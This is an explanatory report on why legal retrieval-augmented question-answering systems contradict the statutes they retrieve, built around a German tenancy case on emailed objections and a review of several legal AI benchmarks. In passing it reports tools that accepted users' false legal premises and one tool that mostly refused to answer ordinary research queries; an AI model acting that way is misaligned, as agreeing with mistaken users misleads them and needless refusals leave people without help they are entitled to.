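# Why language models contradict the legal sources they retrieve

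## What does it mean for an answer to contradict its own source?

Legal question-answering systems answer ordinary-language questions about the law in prose, usually with citations. Many of them use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a retriever first searches for relevant documents and a language model, called the generator, then writes an answer with those documents in its prompt. This is useful to lawyers because a model's training stops at some date, while a publisher can add a new statute to a database the day it appears. But even when the retriever finds the right provision, the generator can write the opposite of what the provision requires.

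A model's parametric knowledge is what it learned in training and can state without being given a document. A closed-book test supplies no documents, so the model can draw only on this knowledge. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of commercial legal research tools, gives the example of a model that has to state the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the US Supreme Court's school segregation case. Parametric knowledge will probably be enough for a famous case, but for an obscure one the model may produce a year that merely looks plausible. A RAG system looks up the case and adds the record to the prompt. The record is then part of the context, which is the text the generator can use for its answer. A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between the context and parametric knowledge, or between two passages within the context.

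### From statute to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the operator of the system splits each statute into passages, often a section or a few hundred words apiece. An embedding model converts every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects receive similar vectors. These vectors make up the index. When a question arrives, the system converts it into a vector *q* by the same method and compares it with each passage vector *d*, commonly by cosine similarity:

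cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The value approaches 1 as the directions of the two vectors converge. It measures similarity in wording and subject, but not whether a passage governs the dispute. Two versions of a section that differ by one word will usually score almost the same, even if that word reverses the result.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) describes a system for German statutes that tries to avoid retrieving the wrong version of a provision. A pattern-matching rule extracts the relevant date from the question, and the system discards every version that was not in force then. The language model names the statute that probably applies. The system embeds the question, takes the six nearest passages by cosine similarity and fetches the full section each belongs to, so that the generator gets whole provisions. Many simpler systems have no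 date filter and pass on the highest-scoring passages.

The question and the selected passages then go into the prompt, and the generator writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and the choice joins the text on which the next step depends. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

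P(answer | question, context) = ∏ₜ P(tokenₜ | question, context, token₁ … tokenₜ₋₁)

The passages enter this calculation as input. Parametric knowledge enters through the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that turn the input into probabilities. Both affect every factor in the product, but no factor measures whether the sentence agrees with the passages. A good model gives a low but nonzero probability to a token that would contradict the statute in the prompt. An instruction to rely only on the supplied text changes the probabilities in the same way as any other text in the prompt. The basic method doesn't check the finished answer against the passages, though some products add a separate check.

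In law, a small slip at this stage can have serious consequences, since "valid" and "invalid" may differ by a single token. Once the model writes the wrong word, that word becomes part of the input for everything it writes next, including its reasons.

### Statutes as text

Statutes are hard to split into passages because their sentences depend on one another. For example, the limitation rules of the German Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, or BGB), cited here in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation, set how long a person has to enforce a claim. Section 195 sets the standard period at three years. Section 196 allows ten years for rights to land, and section 197 allows thirty years for a list of claims that includes those a court has finally established. Section 197(2) then returns some of those claims to the standard period where they concern recurring performance due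 in the future. A passage containing only section 195 is accurate, but there are many disputes it does not govern. Magesh and colleagues point out that a model may also have trained on far more text about the general rule than about the exception, and may stay closer to that training even when the exception is in its context.

Definitions often appear in brackets inside other rules. Section 183 defines "consent" as prior approval, and section 184 defines "ratification" as approval given afterwards, so a reader who takes "consent" in its everyday sense will get the law wrong. Cross-references are another problem. Section 218(2), on withdrawing from a contract, consists entirely of the words "Section 214 (2) applies accordingly," so it is close to useless on its own.

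The text of a legal provision often doesn't include the date it came into force. Section 574b of the German Civil Code, which covers a tenant's objection to the termination of a lease, got its present wording from the *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act, 2024), published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, Germany's federal law gazette. On page 10, the act replaces *schriftlich* ("in writing") in section 574b(1) with *in Textform* ("in text form"). Page 34 gives the effective date only as the first day of the quarter after promulgation, which is 1 January 2025 for an act published on 29 October 2024. The official English translation of the Code includes amendments only up to an act of August 2021, according to the notice on Gesetze im Internet, the government's website for federal law. An index built from that translation would contain the old rule, and nothing in the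 section's text would show that it was outdated.

### An email to the landlord

Prior and colleagues use the amendment in a case written for their benchmark of questions about changes in German statutes. On 10 February 2025 a tenant, M, receives an ordinary notice of termination from the landlord, V. M cannot find another home and on 20 February emails V to object to the termination and set out the grounds of hardship. V rejects the objection as formally invalid because it was not a letter signed by hand.

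V is wrong. For a declaration made in February 2025, section 574b(1) requires text form, which section 126b defines as a legible declaration on a durable medium that names the person making it. An ordinary email meets that definition. V would have been right two months earlier, when the section still required written form, which normally means a handwritten signature. The legal publisher Haufe and a paper on form requirements in tenancy law (Weidt, 2025) both describe the change the same way, so the answer is not really in dispute.

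### Contradicted, unsupported, misgrounded

Suppose the context contains the current section 574b and section 126b. If the system answers that M had to sign the objection by hand, that claim is contradicted, because the source shows it to be false. If the system adds that landlords seldom challenge objections sent by email, that claim is unsupported, because neither section confirms or refutes it. An unsupported claim may well be true, but the reader cannot learn that from the source.

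A misgrounded answer cites a source that does not support it or does not apply. The system might correctly tell M that an email suffices, but cite section 568, which deals with the notice of termination and has a different form requirement. Magesh and colleagues give the example of an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning. They criticise the legal publisher LexisNexis for advertising "linked hallucination-free legal citations" because the linked documents, though real, can be irrelevant to the answer or contradict it.

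The categories overlap, and researchers do not all define them the same way. An answer that cites section 574b for a signature requirement is both contradicted by its source and misgrounded. Magesh and colleagues would code it only as incorrect, because they assess grounding only for correct answers. They count an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. They use "ungrounded" to mean that the key propositions have no citation. This differs from "unsupported", because a sentence without a citation may repeat the supplied statute exactly. Anyone comparing error counts between studies has to check which categories the researchers counted.

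Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it adheres to the supplied documents, whatever their quality. Magesh and colleagues use the word in a legal sense and require support from the law that governs. If the supplied text is out of date, an answer can be grounded in the first sense but not the second. In a lecture on objections to termination, Siegmund (2025) describes written form as the requirement then in force and text form as a future rule. The German tenants' association has both this lecture and Weidt's later paper, which states the opposite about current law, on its website, and a similarity search could return either. A generator that followed Siegmund's passage closely would give M the wrong advice about an email of February 2025.

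| Version of section 574b in the prompt | Answer about M's email | Faithful to the passage? | Correct for February 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Valid | Yes | Yes |
| Current | Invalid without a signature | No | No |
| Before 2025 | Invalid without a signature | Yes | No |
| Before 2025 | Valid, because text form suffices | No | Yes |

An answer that departs from an outdated passage still contradicts its source, even if it gets the law right. The reverse, an answer that matches its source but gets the law wrong, occurs in commercial products. In an example from Magesh and colleagues, LexisNexis's research assistant stated the abortion-law test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* and linked to a later decision that describes it. The later decision is real and still stands, but the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022.

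### Three routes to one wrong answer

Now suppose that the current section 574b is in the prompt and the system replies that M's objection is invalid because M did not sign it. At least three failures could have produced this reply, and we cannot tell which one did from the reply alone.

The model may have reproduced the old rule from training. Until the end of 2024, the law required a tenant's objection to be in written form, with a signature, so a model trained mostly on earlier text has had many chances to learn that rule and few or none to learn the new one. Prior and colleagues call it post-cutoff staleness when a model applies a superseded rule after an amendment. In a closed-book test, this error shows only that the model doesn't know about the change. When the amended section is in the context, the error becomes a knowledge conflict and the answer contradicts its source, because the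 generator had the correct rule as input but its weights still favoured the old one.

Alternatively, the generator may have used the right provision but misunderstood "text form". A reader new to German law could easily take the phrase for a synonym of "written form", and the definitions of both are in Book 1 of the Code, hundreds of sections away from the tenancy rules. A system that splits the Code by section will store them separately and may retrieve section 574b without section 126b. The generator then has to supply the meaning from parametric knowledge, so misreading and stale memory are harder to separate than they seem. The claim that text form requires a signature contradicts section 126b but not section 574b on its own, so whether the answer contradicts "its source" depends on whether the source is the passage in the prompt or the Code as a whole.

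The vocabulary can mislead even people who know the definitions. A court ruling in the database Gesetze Bayern holds that, under section 127, an email generally satisfies a written-form requirement that the parties agreed on in a contract. So an email can count as "written form" when the requirement comes from a contract and fail when it comes from a statute.

On the remaining route, the generator takes a requirement from a neighbouring rule. Section 568(1) requires written form for the notice of termination. Steuertipps' *Kündigung wegen Mieterhöhung*, a template letter for tenants ending their own lease, explains that every tenant on the lease has to sign by hand and that notice by fax or email has no effect. The 2024 act did not change section 568. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Rechts der Wohn- und Geschäftsraummiete* (2026), a tenancy bill that the government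 sent to parliament in July 2026, would change neither section 568 nor section 574b. The law therefore sets a stricter form for V's notice than for M's reply.

A search about M's case is likely to return both provisions because the facts mention a termination, a tenant, an email and a dispute over form. Legal commentary also tends to discuss them together. Haufe notes, for instance, that a landlord who mentions the right to object in the notice letter can hold the tenant to a deadline two months before the notice period ends. A generator with both sections in its context may take two correct premises from the prompt, that a termination needs a signature and that M sent an email, and then wrongly apply the signature requirement to the objection.

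The signature rule could even come from outside residential tenancy law. Section 594f of the Code, which applies to farm leases, reads in full, "Notice of termination requires the written form." The sentence doesn't mention farms. For M's question it is a distractor passage, one that resembles the relevant law but does not govern the question.

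## How often do legal answers contradict the law they were given?

*Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports the most direct measurement so far, though a small one. A legal expert compared 838 claims from generated answers with the legal text, and 31 of them (3.7%) contradicted it. The better-known figures are much higher, up to a third of all answers for one commercial product, but they also include other failures, such as false statements that came from retrieving the wrong document, citations that don't match the claim, and claims that no passage confirms.

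### Commercial tools in 2024

The most quoted figures come from a study by Magesh and colleagues, who ran 202 queries on commercial research tools in spring 2024. They preregistered the queries, filing them publicly before running them, so they could not pick questions afterwards to suit a conclusion. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as the author of an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The tools were LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, the second of which searches only practice articles by the company's own lawyers. GPT-4 answered the same queries without access to any documents.

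The researchers scored every answer by hand. Another scorer, using only the written criteria, rescored 48 of the answers and reached the same verdict on 85.4% of them.

Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers to 65% of the queries, incomplete answers to 18% and hallucinated answers to 17%. Westlaw's figures were 42%, 25% and 33%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over one query in six but was accurate on only 19%. Its answers were incomplete on 62%, meaning that it refused or cited nothing. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But among the queries that each system answered, neither Westlaw nor Ask Practical Law AI was significantly more reliable than GPT-4. With 202 queries, chance alone could move the hallucination rate by about five points in either direction for Lexis+ AI and by six or seven for Westlaw.

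Answer length explains some of the gap between the products. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, and a single false statement was enough to fail an answer.

None of these percentages is a rate of contradiction, because an answer that faithfully repeats an overruled case goes into the same total as one that reverses a good case. The researchers' table of contributing causes comes closer:

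| Contributing cause, as a share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one answer can have several causes. Identifying the causes was also partly guesswork, because the researchers could see which documents each product had retrieved but not which excerpts reached the generator.

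Of the error categories, reasoning errors come closest to contradicting a retrieved source. Westlaw often retrieved documents that looked relevant but drew the wrong conclusion from them. In four of the ten Westlaw errors that the researchers present in detail, the answer states the opposite of what the court held. If 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers involved a reasoning error, then about 20% of all its queries produced one, compared with about 5% for Lexis+ AI. These percentages are only rough estimates of how often answers contradict their sources, because a reasoning error need not contradict any passage, and an answer in another category may.

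Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions to test the vendors' marketing claims, and they say that their rates do not estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. The rates are also out of date, since the study predates both LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August, as LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes. The first version of the study tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, and according to TaxProf Blog, the company objected that this was the wrong tool to test for legal research. The researchers then added the flagship Westlaw product, which did worse than Ask Practical Law AI.

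### Later tests of commercial tools

*VLAIR* (2025), a broader test by the AI benchmarking company Vals AI, put 200 US legal research questions from law firms to three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing where they came from. The legal tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT, which could search the web, scored 80%. All four beat a group of lawyers who worked without generative AI.

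These results look far better than those of 2024, but they don't show that the older products improved. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part, although Thomson Reuters had entered CoCounsel in an earlier Vals report on other legal tasks, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Vendors could also withdraw before publication, which skews the published results towards products that do well.

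The accuracy score measures agreement with a law firm's model answer, not with the source passages. When ChatGPT could not find a judgment or statute, it sometimes said so and then answered from what it had learned in training, and the scorers could give that answer partial credit. This may be fair for a lawyer who needs the right answer, but the answer would count as unsupported in a measure of agreement with sources.

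*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tests Westlaw's and Lexis's tools for comparing the law of all fifty US states. The test has 1,647 yes-or-no questions on unemployment insurance, with an answer key from the US Department of Labor. Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI answered 64% correctly. Both did worse than an ordinary RAG system from an earlier study of the same benchmark.

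The two products had opposite problems. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws it should have found. It was also unstable. On a set of 24 questions, asking about three states at a time instead of all fifty changed 12 of its answers. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws, but about half of its "yes" answers were wrong by the official key. One question was whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefit. Westlaw's tool wrongly answered yes for 20 states, often relying on real statutes that allow deductions for child support or overpaid unemployment benefit but not for food stamps. Answers that rely on such statutes are misgrounded, as this report uses the term.

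Two features of the test make the commercial tools look somewhat worse than they are. Westlaw accepts only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanation accompanying each question. The official answer key was also incomplete. Afane and colleagues checked 181 apparent false positives from STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped build, and found that 135 were real laws the department's attorneys had missed. This raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. They did not recheck all the commercial results, because Westlaw alone had 596 apparent false positives. On three sample questions, 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives and 3 of Lexis's 8 were correct, so a full correction would probably help Westlaw only a little.

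The results from 2024 to 2026 do not establish a trend, because the tests differed. The 2024 queries asked for open-ended answers, while the 2026 test used a different feature of each product on yes-or-no questions in one field of law. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which surveys this literature, finds that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly and do not measure the same tasks.

Lawyers still encounter AI tools that misstate the cases they cite. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a US public defender describes asking the Westlaw and Lexis tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The answer sounds reasonable and cites a case, but the case does not say what the answer says it does. This is one person's experience, so it does not show how often the error occurs.

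### Research systems

Commercial vendors don't reveal what text their generators receive, but researchers who build their own systems have that text and can compare the answer with it.

*Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 on 100 questions about the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, pairing each with three embedding models. It counted an answer as grounded if the retrieved passages supported it, even if those passages were irrelevant to the question. On average, 5.7% of Gemini's answers and 11.3% of GPT-5.2's were ungrounded. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 3% with the best embedding model, which is made by Butler and Butler's company, Isaacus, to 18% with the worst. The score doesn't distinguish answers that contradict a passage from answers that go beyond it.

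Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) try to separate the two in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, using the 317 questions in their own benchmark, ClaimRAG-LAW. Of these, 149 are in English and concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, and 168 are in French and concern Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 drafted the questions and reference answers, and a legal expert reviewed them.

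The eight systems combine two retrievers with four generators. The retrievers are BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and E5, which uses embeddings. The generators are Llama-3.1-8B, Mixtral-8x7B, GPT-4o (listed as GPT-4 in the tables) and GPT-5. The newest dates from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Each generator received ten passages of 600 tokens. A program then split every answer into claims and labelled each as supported, contradicted or neither.

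Das and colleagues report a loose rate, which by their description counts both unsupported and contradicted claims, and a strict rate, which counts only contradicted ones. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one such claim:

| System | GDPR, loose | GDPR, strict | Civil code, loose | Civil code, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama | 29.5 | 20.8 | 45.8 | 24.4 |
| BM25 + Mixtral | 20.1 | 20.8 | 41.1 | 27.9 |
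| BM25 + GPT-4o | 30.9 | 14.7 | 15.5 | 20.8 |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 20.1 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| E5 + Llama | 48.3 | 24.1 | 32.1 | 27.9 |
| E5 + Mixtral | 21.5 | 10.7 | 13.7 | 20.2 |
| E5 + GPT-4o | 20.1 | 11.4 | 9.5 | 14.8 |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 36.2 | 5.3 | 22.0 | 20.8 |

The share of claims that were flawed is much lower than the share of answers, ranging from 1.2% to 17.9% on the loose measure and from 0.9% to 8.8% on the strict one. Most flawed answers contained only one flawed claim. With BM25 retrieval, GPT-5 made about 18 claims per answer on the GDPR, so a fifth of its answers contained a flawed claim even though only 1.5% of its claims were flawed on the loose measure.

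The researchers repeated the test without Mixtral on 142 questions that an outside legal expert wrote, half on each body of law. The loose rate ranged from 4.2% to 42.3% of answers, and the strict rate from 12.7% to 43.7%.

### A strict rate above the loose rate

Something is wrong with these numbers, because the strict rate is higher than the loose rate in five of the sixteen pairs in the table. Every contradicted claim should also count towards the loose rate, so the strict rate can't be higher if both compare the claims with the same text. The gap is widest on the expert's 71 civil-code questions, where E5 with GPT-4o has a loose rate of 8.5% (6 answers) and a strict rate of 23.9% (17 answers). At least 11 answers were therefore marked as containing a contradicted claim on the strict measure but as having no errors on the loose one.

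The benchmark paper explains half of this. Its table has a column for hallucination, and the values are identical to the loose claim rates in all sixteen cases. Das and colleagues define that column more narrowly than the later paper does: a claim counts only if neither the reference answer nor any of the retrieved passages supports it. In symbols, with *A* for the reference answer and *d*₁ to *d*₁₀ for the passages,

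loose rate = share of claims *c* that neither *A* nor any *dᵢ* supports

The loose rate counts only claims that neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supports. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, the reference answer supports 49.6% of the claims. Another 48.9% are missing from the reference answer but supported by a retrieved passage, which leaves a loose rate of 1.5%. The loose rate does not count any claim in that 48.9%, even if the claim contradicts the reference answer.

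The loose rate also leaves out many claims that the retrieved text doesn't support. When GPT-4o answered questions about the GDPR using passages retrieved by E5, 10.9% of its claims had no support in any retrieved passage. The loose rate included only 3.0% of all claims, because the other 7.9% matched the reference answer. The model presumably knew those from training.

Neither paper says what the strict rate compares the claims with. Das and colleagues write that a model with a low strict rate makes fewer claims that "directly contradict the available evidence," which sounds like the retrieved passages. But they list the reference answers, and not the passages, among the materials they examined.

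The odd results could arise whether the strict rate compares claims with the reference answer or with the retrieved text. If it uses the reference answer, a generator that copies an inapplicable rule from a retrieved passage would contradict that answer while having full support in its context. If it uses the retrieved text, a claim could agree with one of the ten passages and conflict with another, since a general rule and its exception often conflict. The list of materials makes the reference answer somewhat more likely, but doesn't confirm it. Until the authors clarify which one they used, the strict rate can't be reliably quoted as the frequency with which these systems contradict the law they retrieved.

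### Contradictions counted by hand

The strict rate is also weak because the software is bad at recognising contradictions. Das and colleagues compared RefChecker, the program that produced the labels in their benchmark, with their legal expert. Among 453 claims about the GDPR, the expert found 7 contradictions. The precision and recall they report imply that the program found one of the 7 and wrongly flagged about 37 other claims, so it reported about five times as many contradictions as the expert did. Among 385 claims about the civil code, it found 8 of 24 contradictions and wrongly flagged 25 other claims.

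The expert's labels are therefore more useful than the automatic rates, even though they cover fewer claims. The expert labelled 1.5% of claims for the GDPR and 6.2% for the civil code as contradicting the legal context. The claims came from 152 answers, so at most about one answer in five contained a contradiction, and fewer if some answers had several. The text neither confirmed nor refuted another 228 claims. These unsupported claims outnumbered contradicted ones by about seven to one, so a rate that combines the two mostly measures unsupported claims.

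The 3.7% figure is still uncertain. One expert labelled the claims, and nobody checked the labels. The expert also set aside 130 of the original 968 claims before labelling the rest. The paper describes the remaining 838 in one place as correct with respect to the legal source, and in another as properly extracted by the program. If some of the discarded claims misstated the law, the true share of contradictions is higher.

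A newer dataset suits the question better. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) had four models answer the Victorian criminal-law questions under six conditions. In three of these, the context contained the supporting passage and nine distractor passages, which gives 1,200 answers written with the right text available. A judge model labelled each attempted answer as fully supported, partially supported, unsupported or contradicted, based on its main conclusion. Franzone and colleagues built the dataset to train reward models, which score other models' answers, and not to estimate error rates. But labels of this kind would make it possible to count contradictions without including failed searches.

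### Questions with a false premise

V, the landlord in the earlier example, might ask a legal research tool why a tenant's emailed objection is invalid without a signature. The question assumes a rule that no longer exists. A good answer has to reject that assumption, although V plainly believes it. A system that accepts the assumption will contradict the current section 574b, even if it has retrieved that section.

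Magesh and colleagues found that the 2024 tools were more accurate on the 22 false-premise queries than on any other category. One of these queries asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and GPT-4 often corrected the user. Ask Practical Law AI seldom hallucinated either, but mostly because it refused to answer. It accepted one false suggestion about Justice Ginsburg's position in the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case and added further errors.

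Many of the research systems of 2026 did worse. One benchmark question asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR doesn't require this, but Das and colleagues report that many systems answered as if it did. The benchmark has only 13 questions of this type. BM25 with Mixtral made at least one flawed claim in each of its five civil-code answers, while BM25 with GPT-5 made none in any of the 13.

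The expert's questions give a larger sample, with 26 false premises on the GDPR and, judging from the percentages, 31 on the civil code. GPT-5 had a perfect record on the smaller sample, but here, with BM25, it gave flawed answers to 8 of the 26 on the GDPR and 10 of the 31 on the civil code. With E5 on the civil code, Llama failed on 17 questions, GPT-5 on 12 and GPT-4o on 2.

Part of the contrast with 2024 comes from the scoring. Das and colleagues use the loose rate here, so an answer that correctly rejects the premise but adds one unsupported remark counts as a failure. Longer answers are more likely to fail this way, and GPT-5 made more claims per answer than GPT-4o. The choice of models also matters. Westlaw's 2024 tool appears to have run on GPT-4, and the GPT-4o systems had the lowest failure rates on the expert's false-premise questions. The evidence therefore shows that some generators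 are poor at rejecting false premises even when given ten passages of law, but not that legal AI systems in general have become worse at it. The samples are too small to rank the better generators.

Recent models have a similar difficulty when the facts of a case conflict. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) gave six of them tax cases in which two stated facts contradicted each other. The strongest models calculated the tax without noting the contradiction and returned the answer to the original, consistent case. The same models reported the contradiction when asked to check the input instead of solving the case.

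## How can we tell whether the retriever or the generator is at fault?

Magesh and colleagues often had to guess why a commercial tool went wrong, because they could not see which excerpts had reached its generator. Researchers who can see the whole prompt can sort the questions into hits, where the retriever delivered the governing provision, and misses, where it did not. They can then count the wrong answers in each group:

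error rate = P(miss) × P(error | miss) + P(hit) × P(error | hit)

The last factor, P(error | hit), is the share of wrong answers among the questions for which the search succeeded.

In a hypothetical system, the retriever finds the right provision for 90% of questions. The generator gets 10% of those questions and half of the others wrong. The total error rate is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.10, or 14%. Nine of every fourteen errors follow a successful search, and a perfect retriever would still leave an error rate of 10%. Halving the retriever's misses would lower the total error rate to 12%, while halving the generator's error rate after successful searches would lower it to 9.5%.

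An answer can contradict the governing provision in its prompt only after a hit, when the retriever has found that provision. After a miss, the answer may still misstate the law or contradict another retrieved passage. P(error | hit) is therefore the relevant measure of this failure, although it also includes errors that don't contradict any retrieved text.

The formula is arithmetic, but the forecast for a perfect retriever assumes that the questions on which the retriever now fails are no harder for the generator than those on which it succeeds. This is doubtful in law, where a question phrased very differently from the statute may be hard both to search for and to answer. P(error | hit) also depends on what else the retriever delivers. A generator may handle section 574b well on its own but badly among nine other tenancy rules.

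### A benchmark where search mattered most

For each of their 100 questions on Victorian criminal law, Butler and Butler recorded whether the system retrieved the passage they had marked as relevant and whether its answer was right.

| Embedding model | Marked passage missed | Wrong answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Wrong answers, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 14% | 5% | 7% |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | 48% | 23% | 24% |
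| Gemini Embedding 001 | 47% | 25% | 27% |

In most rows, there are roughly half as many wrong answers as misses, as we would expect if the generators got about half the questions wrong after a miss and almost none wrong after a hit. We can't prove this from the totals, and Butler and Butler do attribute some failures to the generators in their published error breakdown. But the pattern is very different from the one in the invented example. The choice of embedding model clearly affected correctness, while the difference between the two generators was small enough to be chance.

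This result may not generalise. Butler and Butler wrote questions that shared as few words as possible with the relevant passage, which makes searching hard. They also tried to make that one passage sufficient for the answer, so the generator seldom had to combine rules. Their company's embedding model, Kanon 2, did very well here but scored slightly below general-purpose models on Canadian case law in *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026).

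The benchmark also shows that the effects of the retriever and the generator are hard to separate. With the two weaker embedding models, GPT-5.2 gave grounded answers 9 or 10 percentage points less often than Gemini. With Kanon 2, it gave them 2 points more often, a difference that could be due to chance. Butler and Butler suggest that GPT-5.2 is more likely to invent facts when its context is irrelevant. If so, a better retriever would prevent some errors that seem to be the generator's fault.

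### Assigning each error to a stage

An error taxonomy is a list of error types, usually grouped by the part of the system responsible. The number of errors of each type depends on the order in which researchers apply the tests. Butler and Butler first check whether the retrieved passages support the answer. If they don't, the error is classed as a hallucination, even if the retriever missed the marked passage. If the passages support an incorrect answer, the error is classed as a retrieval error when the marked passage is missing and a reasoning error when it was retrieved.

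The tenant M's emailed objection is valid under the current section 574b. If that section is in the prompt and the system still says M had to sign by hand, the error is classed as a hallucination when no passage supports the statement, but as a reasoning error when section 568 is also in the prompt and the judge accepts it as support. So the number of errors in either category can't be used as a count of contradictions.

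Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, use a finer list of sixteen error types. Three arise when the system splits documents into passages, three in retrieval, two in reranking (a second sorting of the search results) and eight in generation. "Parametric overreliance" corresponds to the explanation that training overrides the text. "Misinterpretation" covers both of the other explanations. In their example of misinterpretation, the question is what sentences two defendants received in two different courts. The answer gives one sentence correctly, but for the other defendant it reports a right to appeal instead of a five-year term. The researchers attribute this to wrongly combining facts about the two defendants.

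Leung and colleagues also built a program to assign errors automatically and compared its results with their own labels for 377 wrong answers. The program assigned the same stage as the human annotators 57.8% of the time. It attributed 122 errors to the generator, but the annotators agreed on only 62 of them and traced most of the rest to retrieval. Part of the disagreement arises because the program first checks whether the generator had enough information, while the annotators looked for the earliest stage at which something went wrong. Automatic counts of "generator errors" may therefore include errors that human annotators would trace to retrieval.

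Leung and colleagues used the same program to test fixes to the earlier stages. When they split the documents at sentence boundaries and passed more passages to the generator, the number of wrong answers fell from 832 to 534. The number attributed to the generator rose only slightly, from 272 to 288, but its share of the total rose from 32.7% to 53.9%. Misinterpretation was now the most common type of error, with 164 cases. Parametric overreliance fell from 4 cases to none, but this is weak evidence about statutes because the questions concerned companies, patients and court cases that the model was unlikely to know from training.

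Commercial systems outside law show a similar mixture of retriever and generator failures. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) examined the failures of one vendor's system in a pilot run and found that the retrieved text contained the correct answer in a third of them. In those cases, the system either declined to answer or answered wrongly. Only wrong answers can contradict the retrieved text, so contradictions make up at most a third of the failures.

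### Tests that separate the three causes

To find the cause of an error rather than just label it, researchers have to change one thing in the prompt and ask again. An oracle test gives the model the correct passages directly, so any error that remains cannot come from the retriever. This test works best alongside a closed-book test and two variations, which M's case can illustrate.

We can first ask the model, without any documents, whether M's email was enough and why. We then ask again with only the current section 574b and the definition of text form in section 126b. In the third run, we replace the German rules with an invented statute of the same structure, which no model can have learned in training. For example, a fictional harbour act might let a boat owner object "in lasting form" to losing a berth, and define lasting form elsewhere as any readable, storable message that names the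 sender. Finally, we return to the real provisions and add section 568, the signature rule for the notice of termination, as a distractor.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of errors:

| Test | Training overrides the text | Model misreads the provision | Model combines the wrong passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Same wrong answer as with the statute | No particular match | No particular match |
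| Right provision alone | Error | Error | No error |
| Invented statute alone | No error | Error | No error |
| Right provision with distractors | Error | Error | Error |

If a question allows only "valid" or "invalid", a wrong answer that matches the model's closed-book answer is uninformative, because any two wrong answers to that question are the same. With four options, two wrong answers chosen at random would agree a third of the time. The test is more informative when the model has to state the rule it relied on, because we can then recognise an old signature requirement.

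If the invented statute uses a familiar phrase such as "written form", the model may apply the meaning it learned in training, and an override will look like a misreading. If the invented statute is simpler than the real one, errors may disappear because the text is easier to read. Distractors make the prompt longer, so a fair comparison also needs a run with irrelevant text of the same length. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so one changed answer proves little. Researchers need to ask many questions, each under every condition, and count how many answers change from right to wrong and how many change from wrong to right.

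Counting both directions matters because a small average gain can hide a lot of damage. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested small models on general-knowledge questions. Pandey first divided the questions into those that a model could answer from memory and those it could not. The largest model in the oracle test, with 7 billion parameters, knew the answer to 18.5% of the questions. Given a passage containing the answer, it got 14.6% of the unknown questions right, but it also got 41.6% of the known ones wrong. The net gain was

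0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6 ≈ 4.2 percentage points

The smaller models failed on 87% to 100% of the questions whose answers they had not known, even when given the answer. They seem unable to use the answer, but most of these failures may not be contradictions. Pandey's program classed 61% of the 7-billion-parameter model's failures as text unrelated to the passage and 24% as refusals. Counting wordy and partly matching answers as correct would raise that model's score on questions it had not known the answers to from 14.6% to about 21%.

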